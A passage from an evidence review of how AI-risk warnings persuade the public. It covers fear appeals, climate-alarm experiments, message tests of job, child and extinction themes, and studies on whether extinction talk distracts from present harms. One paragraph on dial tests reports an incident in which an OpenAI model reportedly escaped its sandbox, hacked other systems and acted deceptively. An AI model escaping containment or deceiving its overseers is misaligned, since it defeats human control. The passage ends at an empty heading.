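In the 71 samples that measured fear directly, the messages raised it by one standard deviation, more than three times their average effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, though the two figures come from partly different samples. In Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen's AI experiment, an article on risks similarly shifted expectations about AI far more than support for regulation.

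As the theory predicts, fear appeals did better when they included reassurance about the response. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals without this reassurance still had a positive average effect, contrary to some versions of the theory, which predict that they will backfire. The researchers caution that comparisons between studies are not randomized, so messages with reassurance may have differed from the rest in other ways that made them more persuasive.

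A smaller meta-analysis, *Threatening communication*, found that threat changed behaviour only when the efficacy of the response was high, with an effect of 0.31. It included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behaviour. Only six studies qualified, so it is a better test but has much less data. The two meta-analyses may not conflict much, because Tannenbaum and colleagues average behaviour together with attitudes and intentions. In their data, messages that stressed only the severity of a danger clearly improved attitudes and intentions, but the interval for behaviour, −0.08 to 0.42, included zero. Alarm without a believable remedy may therefore affect attitudes and intentions more than behaviour.

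### What happened when climate campaigners raised the alarm?

Climate change is a closer comparison to AI than vaccination is, because most remedies depend on governments and companies. Campaigners have also argued for years about how alarming their language should be. In 2019 the *Guardian* announced it would prefer "climate emergency", "crisis" or "breakdown" to "climate change".

Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, tested whether more urgent terms for climate change affect how people respond to news about it. They showed more than 2,300 people mock Associated Press tweets, each with a headline, an image and the opening of a story. The stories covered effects such as wildfires, responses such as states' climate plans, or both. Versions of the same story differed only in whether they used "climate emergency", "climate crisis" or "climate change". The wording did not change how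 people felt about climate change, how strongly they backed policies to limit it, or whether they thought acting would help. But "climate emergency" made the news seem less credible and less newsworthy than "climate change" did.

The subject of a story mattered more than its vocabulary. Feldman told Grist that stories about action tend to make people hopeful, and that people find articles about solutions more credible. Roniger's fear article about AI also had a credibility problem. Feldman suggests that the urgent words had so little effect because the tweets were short and the words had become familiar. By one count, "climate emergency" was 76 times as common in 2021 as in 2018, so readers may have stopped noticing it.

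A larger experiment, *Should We Change the Term We Use for "Climate Change"?*, randomly assigned 5,137 US residents to one of five terms. "Crisis" and "emergency" did not increase people's sense of urgency, support for climate policies or willingness to act, and Republicans, Democrats and independents responded similarly, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change*.

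Changing a word is a mild way to raise the alarm. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested stronger methods in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 exercises or messages, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change.

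The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy and willingness to share a fact about diet and carbon emissions on social media. They also gave people the tedious task of searching through numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page someone finished, up to eight, they paid for a real tree.

The doom message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten, but it reduced the number of trees people earned. A campaign that judged the messages by sharing alone would have chosen one that reduced effort.

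Vlasceanu and colleagues think the doom message may have made individual action seem futile. They also suggest that people may have had limited time for the survey, since the exercises that reduced tree planting took the longest. One of those exercises was writing a letter for a child to read in the future about what the writer was doing for the climate. It raised policy support by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, more than any other exercise. It reduced tree planting without conveying despair, so lost time is a plausible reason for at least part of the drop. When the researchers adjusted for time, five exercises increased tree planting, but the doom message was not among them.

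An exercise that made climate change feel less distant raised belief in it by 2.3 points, a small gain but the largest of the 11 interventions, although it also reduced tree planting. Unlike Menon and Zhang's texts, the exercise did more than give a date. In a later tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, the most effective strategies guided people to think about future outcomes for themselves and people close to them. Making a danger personal may therefore move people more than making it imminent.

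### How much of this applies to AI?

The gap between sharing and effort probably does apply to warnings about AI. People might share an extinction warning because it is frightening, but not spend an afternoon acting on it. In the meta-analysis, fear appeals did about twice as well with one-time actions as with repeated ones, which gives campaigners some reason to ask for a single, quick action such as signing a petition. The experiments on wording suggest that calling AI an "emergency" would add little to an article that already explains the danger.

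Other results may not apply as well to AI. Average belief in climate change was already about 86 out of 100 in the 63-country test, which left little room for a message to raise it. Opinions about AI are newer, and Boffa and colleagues describe AI as not yet strongly polarizing in advanced democracies. A warning about AI may therefore reach more people who haven't made up their minds, and move them further.

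AI warnings are at a disadvantage to climate warnings on efficacy, people's sense that they can do something about a threat. Someone who worries about the climate can eat less meat or pay for trees, even if the effect is tiny, but someone who worries about extinction from AI can do almost nothing outside of political action. If fear-appeal theory is right, that should make people more likely to avoid the subject. Climate experiments can't show whether this disadvantage outweighs the advantage of people's less settled opinions about AI.

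### Do alarming messages backfire?

Menon and Zhang's earlier dates had no detectable effect in either direction. Grist uses "backfired" to describe the lower credibility of "climate emergency", but the phrase did not lower support for climate policy. A loss of credibility could still matter over time if readers begin to ignore the outlet or the campaign, which an experiment with a few tweets would not detect.

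A warning can also fail by making people fatalistic. They believe it but think nothing will help, so a survey that measures only concern would count them as persuaded. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) reports a hint of this among 1,654 American parents. Some read a factual report that described a good and a bad climate future. Others read about the same futures in a letter that AI had written in the voice of a person living in 2050, in some cases the reader's own child. The letters increased empathy for future generations but also made the good future seem less likely, and they had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations.

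That last result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. The researchers also kept only participants who opened both scenarios, which left 659 people in the report group but 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. The parents who stayed for both letters may have been unusually interested, which would tend to exaggerate the letters' benefits. Even so, the estimated effects on policy support were almost exactly zero.

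True backfire, in which people move away from the sender's position, seems to be rare. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the backfire effect*, note that recent studies failed to find it even under conditions that should favour it. Full Fact's *Does the “backfire effect” exist—and does it matter for factcheckers?* also concludes that it is unusual. Both reviews are about correcting false beliefs, so they are only indirect evidence on warnings. In a more direct test, Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for backfire across many kinds of message, action and audience and found no condition that reliably produced it. The closest was a group of 18 samples in which the message mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, where the average effect was −0.11, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.18.

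Some reported cases of urgent language backfiring have not held up in later work. Grist describes a 2013 study in which students who read about a "climate crisis" were less concerned than those who read other terms. It also describes a Taiwanese experiment, *Comparing the effects of climate change labelling*, in which the phrase backfired among conservatives. Feldman and Hart found neither effect. An apparent backfire can also result from poor measurement, or from participants guessing what a study is about and adjusting their answers. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a climate replication study, considers both explanations for its finding that a message seemed to weaken left-wing participants' intentions to act.

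The best evidence of a backfire comes from the 63-country test, where the doom message lowered support for climate policy among people whose initial belief in climate change was between 0 and 65 out of 100. But for those who saw the message, Vlasceanu and colleagues estimated initial belief with a statistical model rather than asking about it. Average belief was also so high that relatively few people can have been strong doubters. The result is still a good reason to check how sceptics respond to a warning before sending it to everyone.

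In the AI experiments by Roniger, by Palm and colleagues, and by Menon and Zhang, warnings did not lower average support for regulation or other policy responses below the control group's level. They could still have lowered support among sceptics. Suppose a fifth of Menon and Zhang's participants doubted that AI posed any serious threat. Each group would then contain about 122 doubters, and the margin of error for a difference between two such groups would be about 12.5 percentage points. An early forecast could have cut doubters' support for a policy by 10 points without producing a statistically significant result.

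## Do warnings about jobs and children persuade better than warnings about extinction?

Some campaigners for stricter AI rules have concluded that they should open with lost jobs, harm to children or data centres' electricity use, which are easier to picture than extinction. When researchers ask people which warnings are most compelling, those about jobs and children come out ahead of those about extinction. Far fewer experiments measure whether such warnings change people's views on policy. In those experiments, a warning about a familiar harm shifts views a little, as broader warnings about AI do.

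### How people ranked 18 messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans online on October 20 and 21, 2025, to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling.

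Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about children also did very well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. The researchers give only this order in the text and show the scores in charts, but even the exact gaps would be hard to interpret. The scores come from maximum difference scaling, which measures how often people preferred one message to the others on the list. They can't be converted into a number of signatures or a change in support for regulation.

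The study randomized which four messages appeared together, but everyone saw messages on all the themes. It had no control group, and the team didn't compare people's views before and after reading. The study is therefore a message test based on ratings, and its ranking is relative. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so some theme would have finished first and another last whether all 18 messages were persuasive or none were.

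Each person saw 60 messages in all, so each of the 18 came up about 3,500 times across the sample. That is plenty for comparing these particular messages, but it is much less certain that three messages can represent a whole theme. One message about a chatbot therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real pulled down the average for mental health. Without it, that theme would have scored about zero, with people choosing its messages as best and worst almost equally often. Other extinction messages might also have scored differently.

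In the paper's results, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract and the summary in Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* therefore overstate the result slightly when they describe the theme as the lowest-performing "across all demographics".

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while people more often picked inequality and mental health as least persuasive. Much of the job loss that people fear from AI also lies in the future, so the results don't divide neatly into present harms that persuade and future harms that don't. Jobs and weapons may be alike in that people already know what losing a job or a city would mean.

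Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction scored low. Reminders of death make people defensive, people underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from other fields and have no direct evidence about AI. The first reason has fairly weak support even in other fields, since Tannenbaum and colleagues did not find that fear appeals mentioning death reliably backfire.

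All three organisations behind the test have an interest in its subject. The Seismic Foundation works to raise public concern about AI, Blue State is a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations is a think tank that wants policies to reduce AI risks. They write in their paper that the public needs to be mobilised. They had no obvious reason to want the extinction warnings to do worse, since they consider the risk real. But Seismic's earlier polling had led them to favour jobs and relationships as themes, and they wrote the messages themselves.

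### What changed between two rounds of dial tests?

*UK Compass*, a British report on AI and voters, used a dial test to have people rate how persuasive five policy messages were. In a dial test, people turn a dial or move a slider as they listen to a script, so researchers can see line by line where the reaction improves or worsens. This helps scriptwriters find weak lines to cut, but it only records reactions during the script, which may differ from what people believe a day later.

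*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first round was on July 28 and 29, and the second was on August 13 and 20. The scripts used in both rounds argued for safety rules. The first script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

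For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the Hugging Face incident. Engagious says an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (a closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and acted deceptively. OpenAI published a technical report about the incident, according to the online essay *We should have focused on AI risk communication*. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that people no longer saw talk of catastrophic risks as fearmongering, and that the new script worked with both liberals and conservatives.

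Engagious changed several things at once, so its focus groups don't establish that a real incident persuades conservatives where executives fail. It removed the executives as well as adding the incident, and conservatives may have disliked hearing from them. The second script also acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a better-received one that AI is dehumanizing. The rounds took place at least two weeks apart, possibly with different participants, and a focus group is small enough for one forceful speaker to affect everyone else.

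An experiment could separate two of these explanations by testing four versions of one script: executives only, the incident only, both, and neither. Researchers would randomly assign people to the versions in the same week and ask everyone the same questions afterward. If conservatives responded well to the version with neither, the incident would not explain their response.

The Engagious document doesn't name the client or report sample sizes or scores. It calls the competing "techno-optimistic" script the "opposition", which suggests that the client wanted more regulation. As a message-testing firm, Engagious also has a commercial reason to report that its rewrite worked.

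The dial tests don't compare warnings about present harms with warnings about extinction, because the script used both. It began with jobs, data centres, children and privacy, moved to the incident and then to future catastrophe, and ended with regulations. Engagious expected that starting with familiar problems would earn listeners' trust before they heard about unfamiliar ones. Engagious didn't test another order, so this remains a reasonable guess.

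Participants in the first round supported six specific measures, including government testing of AI systems and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred these measures to "more regulation" in general. If larger samples confirm this, campaigners for such rules may not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction.

### Why the favourite message may not be the one that persuades

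People who are asked which message would persuade them may choose the one they already agree with. They could choose a warning about jobs most often even if it changes their views very little, because most people were worried about jobs before they read it. A few people might learn something new from a less popular warning.

Knowing which warning people prefer isn't enough to tell which one persuades better. In an invented example, 70 of 100 people prefer a warning about jobs and 30 prefer one about extinction, but the jobs warning raises support for a law from 60% to 62%, while the extinction warning raises it from 60% to 65%. The less popular warning is more persuasive here, but the reverse could equally be true.

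Grace and Young's dummy argument about music production is a small example of such a mismatch. People found it compelling, but it ranked near the bottom for raising their estimates of the danger. The "doom and gloom" climate message, which increased sharing but reduced tree planting, is stronger evidence against relying on a single measure.

Campaigns can also mistake agreement for persuasion. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute for Family Studies polled voters on whether they agreed with public figures' statements about AI. Those who agreed may have already held that view for years.

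Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, tested an advertisement that said AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. It measured how far the advertisement moved voters toward Democratic candidates. ITIF, a think tank that tends to oppose strict regulation of technology, criticizes the test in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) and says the figure has no credible basis. If ITIF is right, any shift the test found was a response to an exaggerated claim, and an accurate warning about jobs might move voters less.

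### Do warnings about familiar harms change people's answers?

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered survey experiment on a present-day concern, the energy AI uses. The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific and analysed answers from 2,142. Some participants read that AI could help buildings save energy. Others read that AI's demand for electricity could rival that of whole countries, and that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. Each text was attributed to a scientist for some readers and to a news outlet for others. A control group read nothing.

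On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points. On the same scale, it raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points, from an average of about 42. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen found a similar gap between expectations and support for regulation with their article on AI's general risks, so describing a concrete, present harm evidently doesn't remove the gap.

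The increase in support for regulation is also somewhat uncertain. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted an increase, so they used a one-sided test, which counts only chance results in that direction. It gives a P value of 0.027. A conventional two-sided test gives 0.053, or 0.10 if the analysis leaves out background characteristics such as age and trust in scientists. The strictest correction for testing ten primary hypotheses would raise the one-sided value to 0.27. The difference between the two texts is much clearer, with readers of the negative text supporting regulation about 10 points more than readers of the positive one (P < 0.001).

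The negative text discussed only energy, yet it also lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points. This somewhat supports the idea that a narrow concern can make people warier of AI as a whole. But the question did not mention catastrophe, and the study had no text about extinction for comparison. A Canadian public research council with no evident stake in the result supported the work.

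Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on jobs in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, the survey of 11,418 people that found widespread pessimism about AI and work. In late 2024, they randomly assigned participants to a control group or to an invented politician's statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.

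In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement, which warned about jobs, raised that share by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign any of three petitions. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about 3 points. In a follow-up with 2,991 of the participants a couple of months later, the groups no longer differed in their support for intervention.

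Intentions were also a poor guide to behaviour. Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% of the sample did. Part of that gap may exist because the polling company allowed the link to the petitions only at the end of the survey. The researchers could not trace signatures to the statement each person had read, so nobody knows whether the job warning produced any. The researchers had grants from the Province of Bolzano in Italy, and a research foundation paid one member's salary. Neither funder has an obvious interest in which AI messages persuade people.

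Neither experiment included an extinction warning. Social Change Lab's randomized trial in Britain did. The results reported in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* agree with the American message test about extinction but much less about jobs:

| Theme | Trippenbach and colleagues, US: which message is most compelling | Social Change Lab, UK: index of willingness to act |
|---|---|---|
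| Environment | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | Highest | 58 |
| Relationships | Not tested | 38 |
| Children | High | Not tested separately |
| Extinction | Lowest | 14 |

The countries, texts and measures all differ, so the table can't show why warnings about jobs did less well in Britain. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups suggest one explanation. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. People who object to a data centre, by contrast, usually know which council will decide on it.

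The British trial is better evidence than a ranking, because each harm's score comes from people assigned to read about that harm. According to the essay, anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but this is only a correlation, since the researchers assigned texts and not emotions. Social Change Lab wants campaigners to use its findings, and its $52,750 funding request for message experiments, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, included money for a workshop with practitioners.

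### Should campaigns begin with present harms?

Part of the case for warning about jobs and children is that these issues may attract more public attention. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that politicians rarely act against a powerful industry unless voters care about the issue, and that three years of prominent extinction warnings have not produced a mass movement. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low through 2025, while news about suicides linked to chatbots brought far more searches and coincided with a rise in searches for "AI regulation". The researchers concede that search data are volatile and may not predict lasting engagement.

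The rest of the case is that regulators could also use laws prompted by more familiar harms against catastrophic risks. After a suicide linked to a chatbot, for example, a new law might require safety tests before release and independent audits, make companies liable and protect whistleblowers. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the example of Molly Russell, a British girl whose death a coroner partly attributed to online content. Her father's campaign preceded the Online Safety Act, which covers much more than the content that harmed her.

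Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that this route might lead lawmakers to answer public anger with age limits or parental controls and leave the more dangerous systems unregulated. They call the overlap between the two kinds of regulation the least proven part of their argument.

Its comparison of turnout is also weak. About 300 people marched through London in what it describes as the biggest protest yet by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one Pennsylvania data centre. Marching takes far more effort than signing a petition, and the people in Pennsylvania were defending their own town.

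People who still want to talk about extinction can reasonably reply that these tests mostly measure how a message appeals to someone who reads it briefly, not whether the reader understands the risk. "AI could take your job" needs almost no explanation, but the claim that people could lose control of AI depends on several steps that a one-line message leaves out. Its low score may therefore reflect the format as much as the subject. A campaigner who needs support for a pause, or for limits on systems that don't exist yet, may also find that people who joined over jobs are satisfied with retraining schemes.

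Some evidence supports this reply, but none of it is strong. The Engagious participants took catastrophe more seriously after hearing a specific account of how an AI system had misbehaved. Wilson reports that after a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, 52% of readers called themselves moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. But those readers were estimating how much their own views had changed, and neither study checked what people had understood. A better test would be to give people equally long explanations of job loss and extinction, then ask them some weeks later to explain the danger in their own words and to choose between specific policies.

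The best message may also depend on the audience. A three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, according to the same essay that advises against using it on voters. Legislators can spend an hour discussing an argument in a private meeting, but few voters will spend that long on a leaflet. Nobody has tested whether arguments about jobs or children would have persuaded as many parliamentarians.

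## Does talk of extinction draw concern away from present harms?

An extinction warning that persuades nobody may still do damage if it distracts people or institutions from the harms AI causes today. Experiments from 2024 give fairly good evidence that reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't make people much less concerned about those harms. There is far less evidence on whether years of such warnings have changed what newspapers cover, what foundations fund or what legislatures debate.

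### Two claims in one

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from the press of the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in 2024 that putting all the focus on extinction "takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees extinction warnings as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI companies. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also said that current problems deserve full attention, so the claim doesn't come only from the industry's critics.

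The claim that talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms combines a claim about individuals with one about institutions. An individual might become less concerned about biased hiring software after hearing about extinction. An institution, such as a newspaper, a foundation or a parliament, might spend time and money on extinction that it would otherwise have spent on biased hiring software. Either could happen without the other. An editor could drop a series on the software while readers still cared about it, and readers could lose interest while a regulator kept working on the problem.

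Swoboda and colleagues turn the claim into an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI and leads technology executives to dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, companies to steer public discussion toward future risks, and politicians to write laws about AI systems that don't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from addressing real harms. All of these effects concern institutions, so no survey of the public could settle this version of the argument.

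For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the worry about AI and the nearly eightfold rise in generative AI funding from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Executives have a lot of influence over AI policy, but they have also had it in many other industries, including tobacco and energy, where they typically played risks down. The researchers cite Google's decision to take an image generator offline in 2024, after it produced inaccurate and biased pictures, as evidence that companies still respond to present harms.

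They judge the claim "largely unsupported" but concede that some distraction is possible. A company could talk only about future systems and play down current harms. Remedies for present harms may also compete with remedies for extinction risk, because cleaning biased and toxic text out of training data might do nothing to prevent extinction.

This analysis is better evidence that critics haven't proved their case than that they are wrong. It offers a plausible rival explanation for the trend but doesn't measure what caused it. One member of the team works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development, so the team isn't wholly disinterested.

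### Do people have a limited amount of worry?

The claim about individuals resembles the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis from risk psychology, which Elke Weber put forward in the 1990s. It holds that people can worry only so much, so concern about one threat falls as another becomes more pressing. Grist (2010) describes an early study in which Argentine farmers rated their worry about political, economic and climate risks and then saw a climate forecast. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reports that greater concern about the climate went with less concern about politics. Other researchers found that concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008.

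The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harsher test of whether one worry displaces another. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. If worry were strictly limited, three months of lockdown should have reduced concern about climate change. Three of the four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

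But the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. People were evidently talking about climate change less without thinking it less serious. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber (2023), also found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They conclude that attention may be limited, but that the evidence for a limit on worry is weak.

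Neither pandemic study had a comparison group that lived through the same months without COVID-19. Climate protests and Australian wildfires were also in the news between Evensen and colleagues' two surveys. They might have raised concern about climate change, and the pandemic might then have lowered it.

Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe two experiments with conflicting results. Genschel and colleagues found that Europeans supported climate policies less when a message mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression than when it dealt only with the climate. Rinscheid and Koos tested the effect of the war in Ukraine and found no such drop in Germans' willingness to support climate action.

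Fear of one threat may also increase fear of related threats, as affect generalization theory predicts. Błaszczyk and Dyczek surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians in 2023. Of those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly concerned about bad weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. This is only a correlation, and people who choose the top answer to one question may tend to choose it for others.

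Whether one worry reduces or increases another may depend on which rises first. *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern* (Marasco and colleagues, 2023) modelled answers to a regular European Union survey in 31 countries from 2012 to 2019. In the model, rising concern about the economy reduced concern about the environment 61% of the time, while rising concern about the environment increased concern about the economy 62% of the time. However, the survey let people name at most two issues, so a new worry often had to replace an old one even if the person still cared about both.

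Most of this research compares two quite different threats. People might blame AI for both extinction and biased hiring software, so a reader who becomes warier of AI could easily become more concerned about both. Climate research can't show whether this effect is stronger than any shift of concern away from AI's present harms, but it does suggest that researchers should measure attention separately from concern.

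### What did extinction headlines do?

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about individuals directly in three studies. They recruited 3,000 Americans on February 1, 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on May 21, and 4,800 Americans on June 13. Nobody took part twice. As before, participants read headlines about extinction, immediate harms or AI's benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers preregistered 18 hypotheses for the first study, 27 for the second and 24 for the third.

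Hoes and Gilardi asked three kinds of question about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. "Capability" was how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" was the chance that the outcome would happen within ten years. "Impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines, as reported in their article.

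| What people rated | Study | Scale | Treatment effect | P value | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
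| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A P value reported here as 0.00 is less than 0.005. The headlines clearly made extinction seem more possible, but only by 0.25 to 0.28 points, or 6% to 7% of the five-point scale's range.

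Of the seven estimates for immediate harms, six are positive. In Study 1, people who had read about extinction also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms. Affect generalization theory would predict this increase, whereas distraction would produce a decrease. The effect was weaker in Study 3 and was not significant after correction for multiple tests, so these results are not enough to conclude that extinction warnings raise concern about present harms.

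The exception is the fall in perceived impact in Study 2, which did not appear in Study 3. Correcting for multiple tests is less helpful here than usual, because people worried about distraction are more concerned about missing a real effect than about reporting a false one. The range of effects consistent with the data is more informative for them than whether a P value falls below 0.05.

### How much distraction could Study 3 have missed?

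The article gives no margin of error for the impact result in Study 3, but the rounded figures allow a rough calculation. A P value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.76 standard errors from zero. The estimate is 0.11, so the standard error is 0.11 / 0.76, or about 0.15. The 95% interval is then:

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146 ≈ −0.18 to +0.40

Study 3 therefore makes it unlikely that the headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by more than about 0.2 points on the 1-to-10 scale. If 18 of every 100 readers lowered their rating by one point and the rest kept theirs the same, the average would fall by 0.18. Intervals calculated the same way run from about −0.18 to +0.32 for likelihood and from about −0.11 to +0.39 for capability on the ten-point scale. On all three measures, the results are consistent with a small amount of distraction but not a large one.

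A small fall in concern about present harms might still matter, given how little the headlines changed views of existential risk. They raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential risks by only 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, so they were unlikely to change views of present harms dramatically. A stronger message might increase both effects or neither.

The impact results from Studies 2 and 3 also differ by 0.53 points, which is more than chance would usually produce. Their simple average is about −0.15, with an interval from roughly −0.36 to +0.05, so a modest fall in perceived impact remains possible if the two studies deserve equal weight. There are reasons to trust Study 3 more, since it was larger and asked each person to rate every statement, while people in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. But half of Study 2's participants were British and none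 of Study 3's were, so Study 3 can't rule out a difference between the countries.

The impact question is an odd measure. People rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate risks, which, taken literally, means that the end of humanity would have no more impact than biased decisions or job losses. Some people probably rated how important or realistic the problems seemed instead.

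### What one sitting with five headlines can't show

Critics of extinction talk mostly object to a steady stream of it over months or years, but Hoes and Gilardi showed people one batch of headlines and asked for ratings in the same survey. Repetition might wear down concern about other harms, or people might get used to the warnings and ignore them. Any distraction that happened before 2024 would also have affected the control group, so comparing the groups would not reveal it.

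That group read no headlines, so a general effect of reading about AI could also hide some distraction. In real life, an article about extinction often replaces another article, such as a report on biased software, and readers miss what that report would have taught them. To measure that loss, researchers would compare people who read extinction headlines with people who read about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups, but the coefficients in their article don't measure the difference between them.

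The experiments also measured beliefs about AI rather than worry, attention or effort. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a press release about the experiments, says people are "much more worried" about present risks. The ratings support only the claim that people thought immediate harms were more likely and AI was more capable of causing them. This fits the message tests in which warnings about jobs and children did better than warnings about extinction, but neither kind of study shows how people would divide their time.

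Some of the 19 outcomes that Hoes and Gilardi list would come closer to doing so. Participants ranked risks against each other, rated the importance of other social issues, said whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development, and had a chance to sign one. Study 2 also asked about AI policies. The main article describes these measures only briefly and gives no results for them. The rankings would be especially useful because they made people choose between risks. The petition would show whether extinction headlines changed what people were willing to do. Hoes and Gilardi made their data public, so other researchers can examine both measures.

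In the press release, Hoes says only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones. This is more cautious than the article's title, and it fits the evidence better than a flat statement that such narratives do not distract.

### What do people who reject the warning care about instead?

Some people think that extinction from AI competes for attention with more important problems. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a 2023 survey of 1,101 Americans recruited through Prolific. Respondents read the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence extinction statement, said whether they agreed and explained why. The researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 people who disagreed.

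The most common reason, which 36% of them gave, was that other priorities mattered more. That is about 123 people, or 11% of everyone surveyed. In the same group, 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said that AI wasn't a threat yet. One person could give several reasons.

These answers support the distraction claim less than they may seem to. The claim is about how people weigh one AI risk against another, but people who named other priorities often meant climate change, war or pandemics, not biased software or deepfakes. Some of those who doubted extinction did mention present dangers from AI, including one who thought governments using the technology on their own people were a much greater danger.

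The statement itself probably prompted many of the comparisons, because it puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several people objected only that AI wasn't as bad as nuclear war, which doesn't show whether they wanted it regulated. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know their real reasons and may invent a sensible one when asked.

Younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to name other priorities (43% versus 28%). The gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the researchers found it while exploring the data and call for a larger study to confirm it. The gap may reflect young people's concern about the climate. If so, a campaigner who compares AI with other global threats could lose some young readers by seeming to rank climate change below AI.

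### Does the distraction claim itself persuade people?

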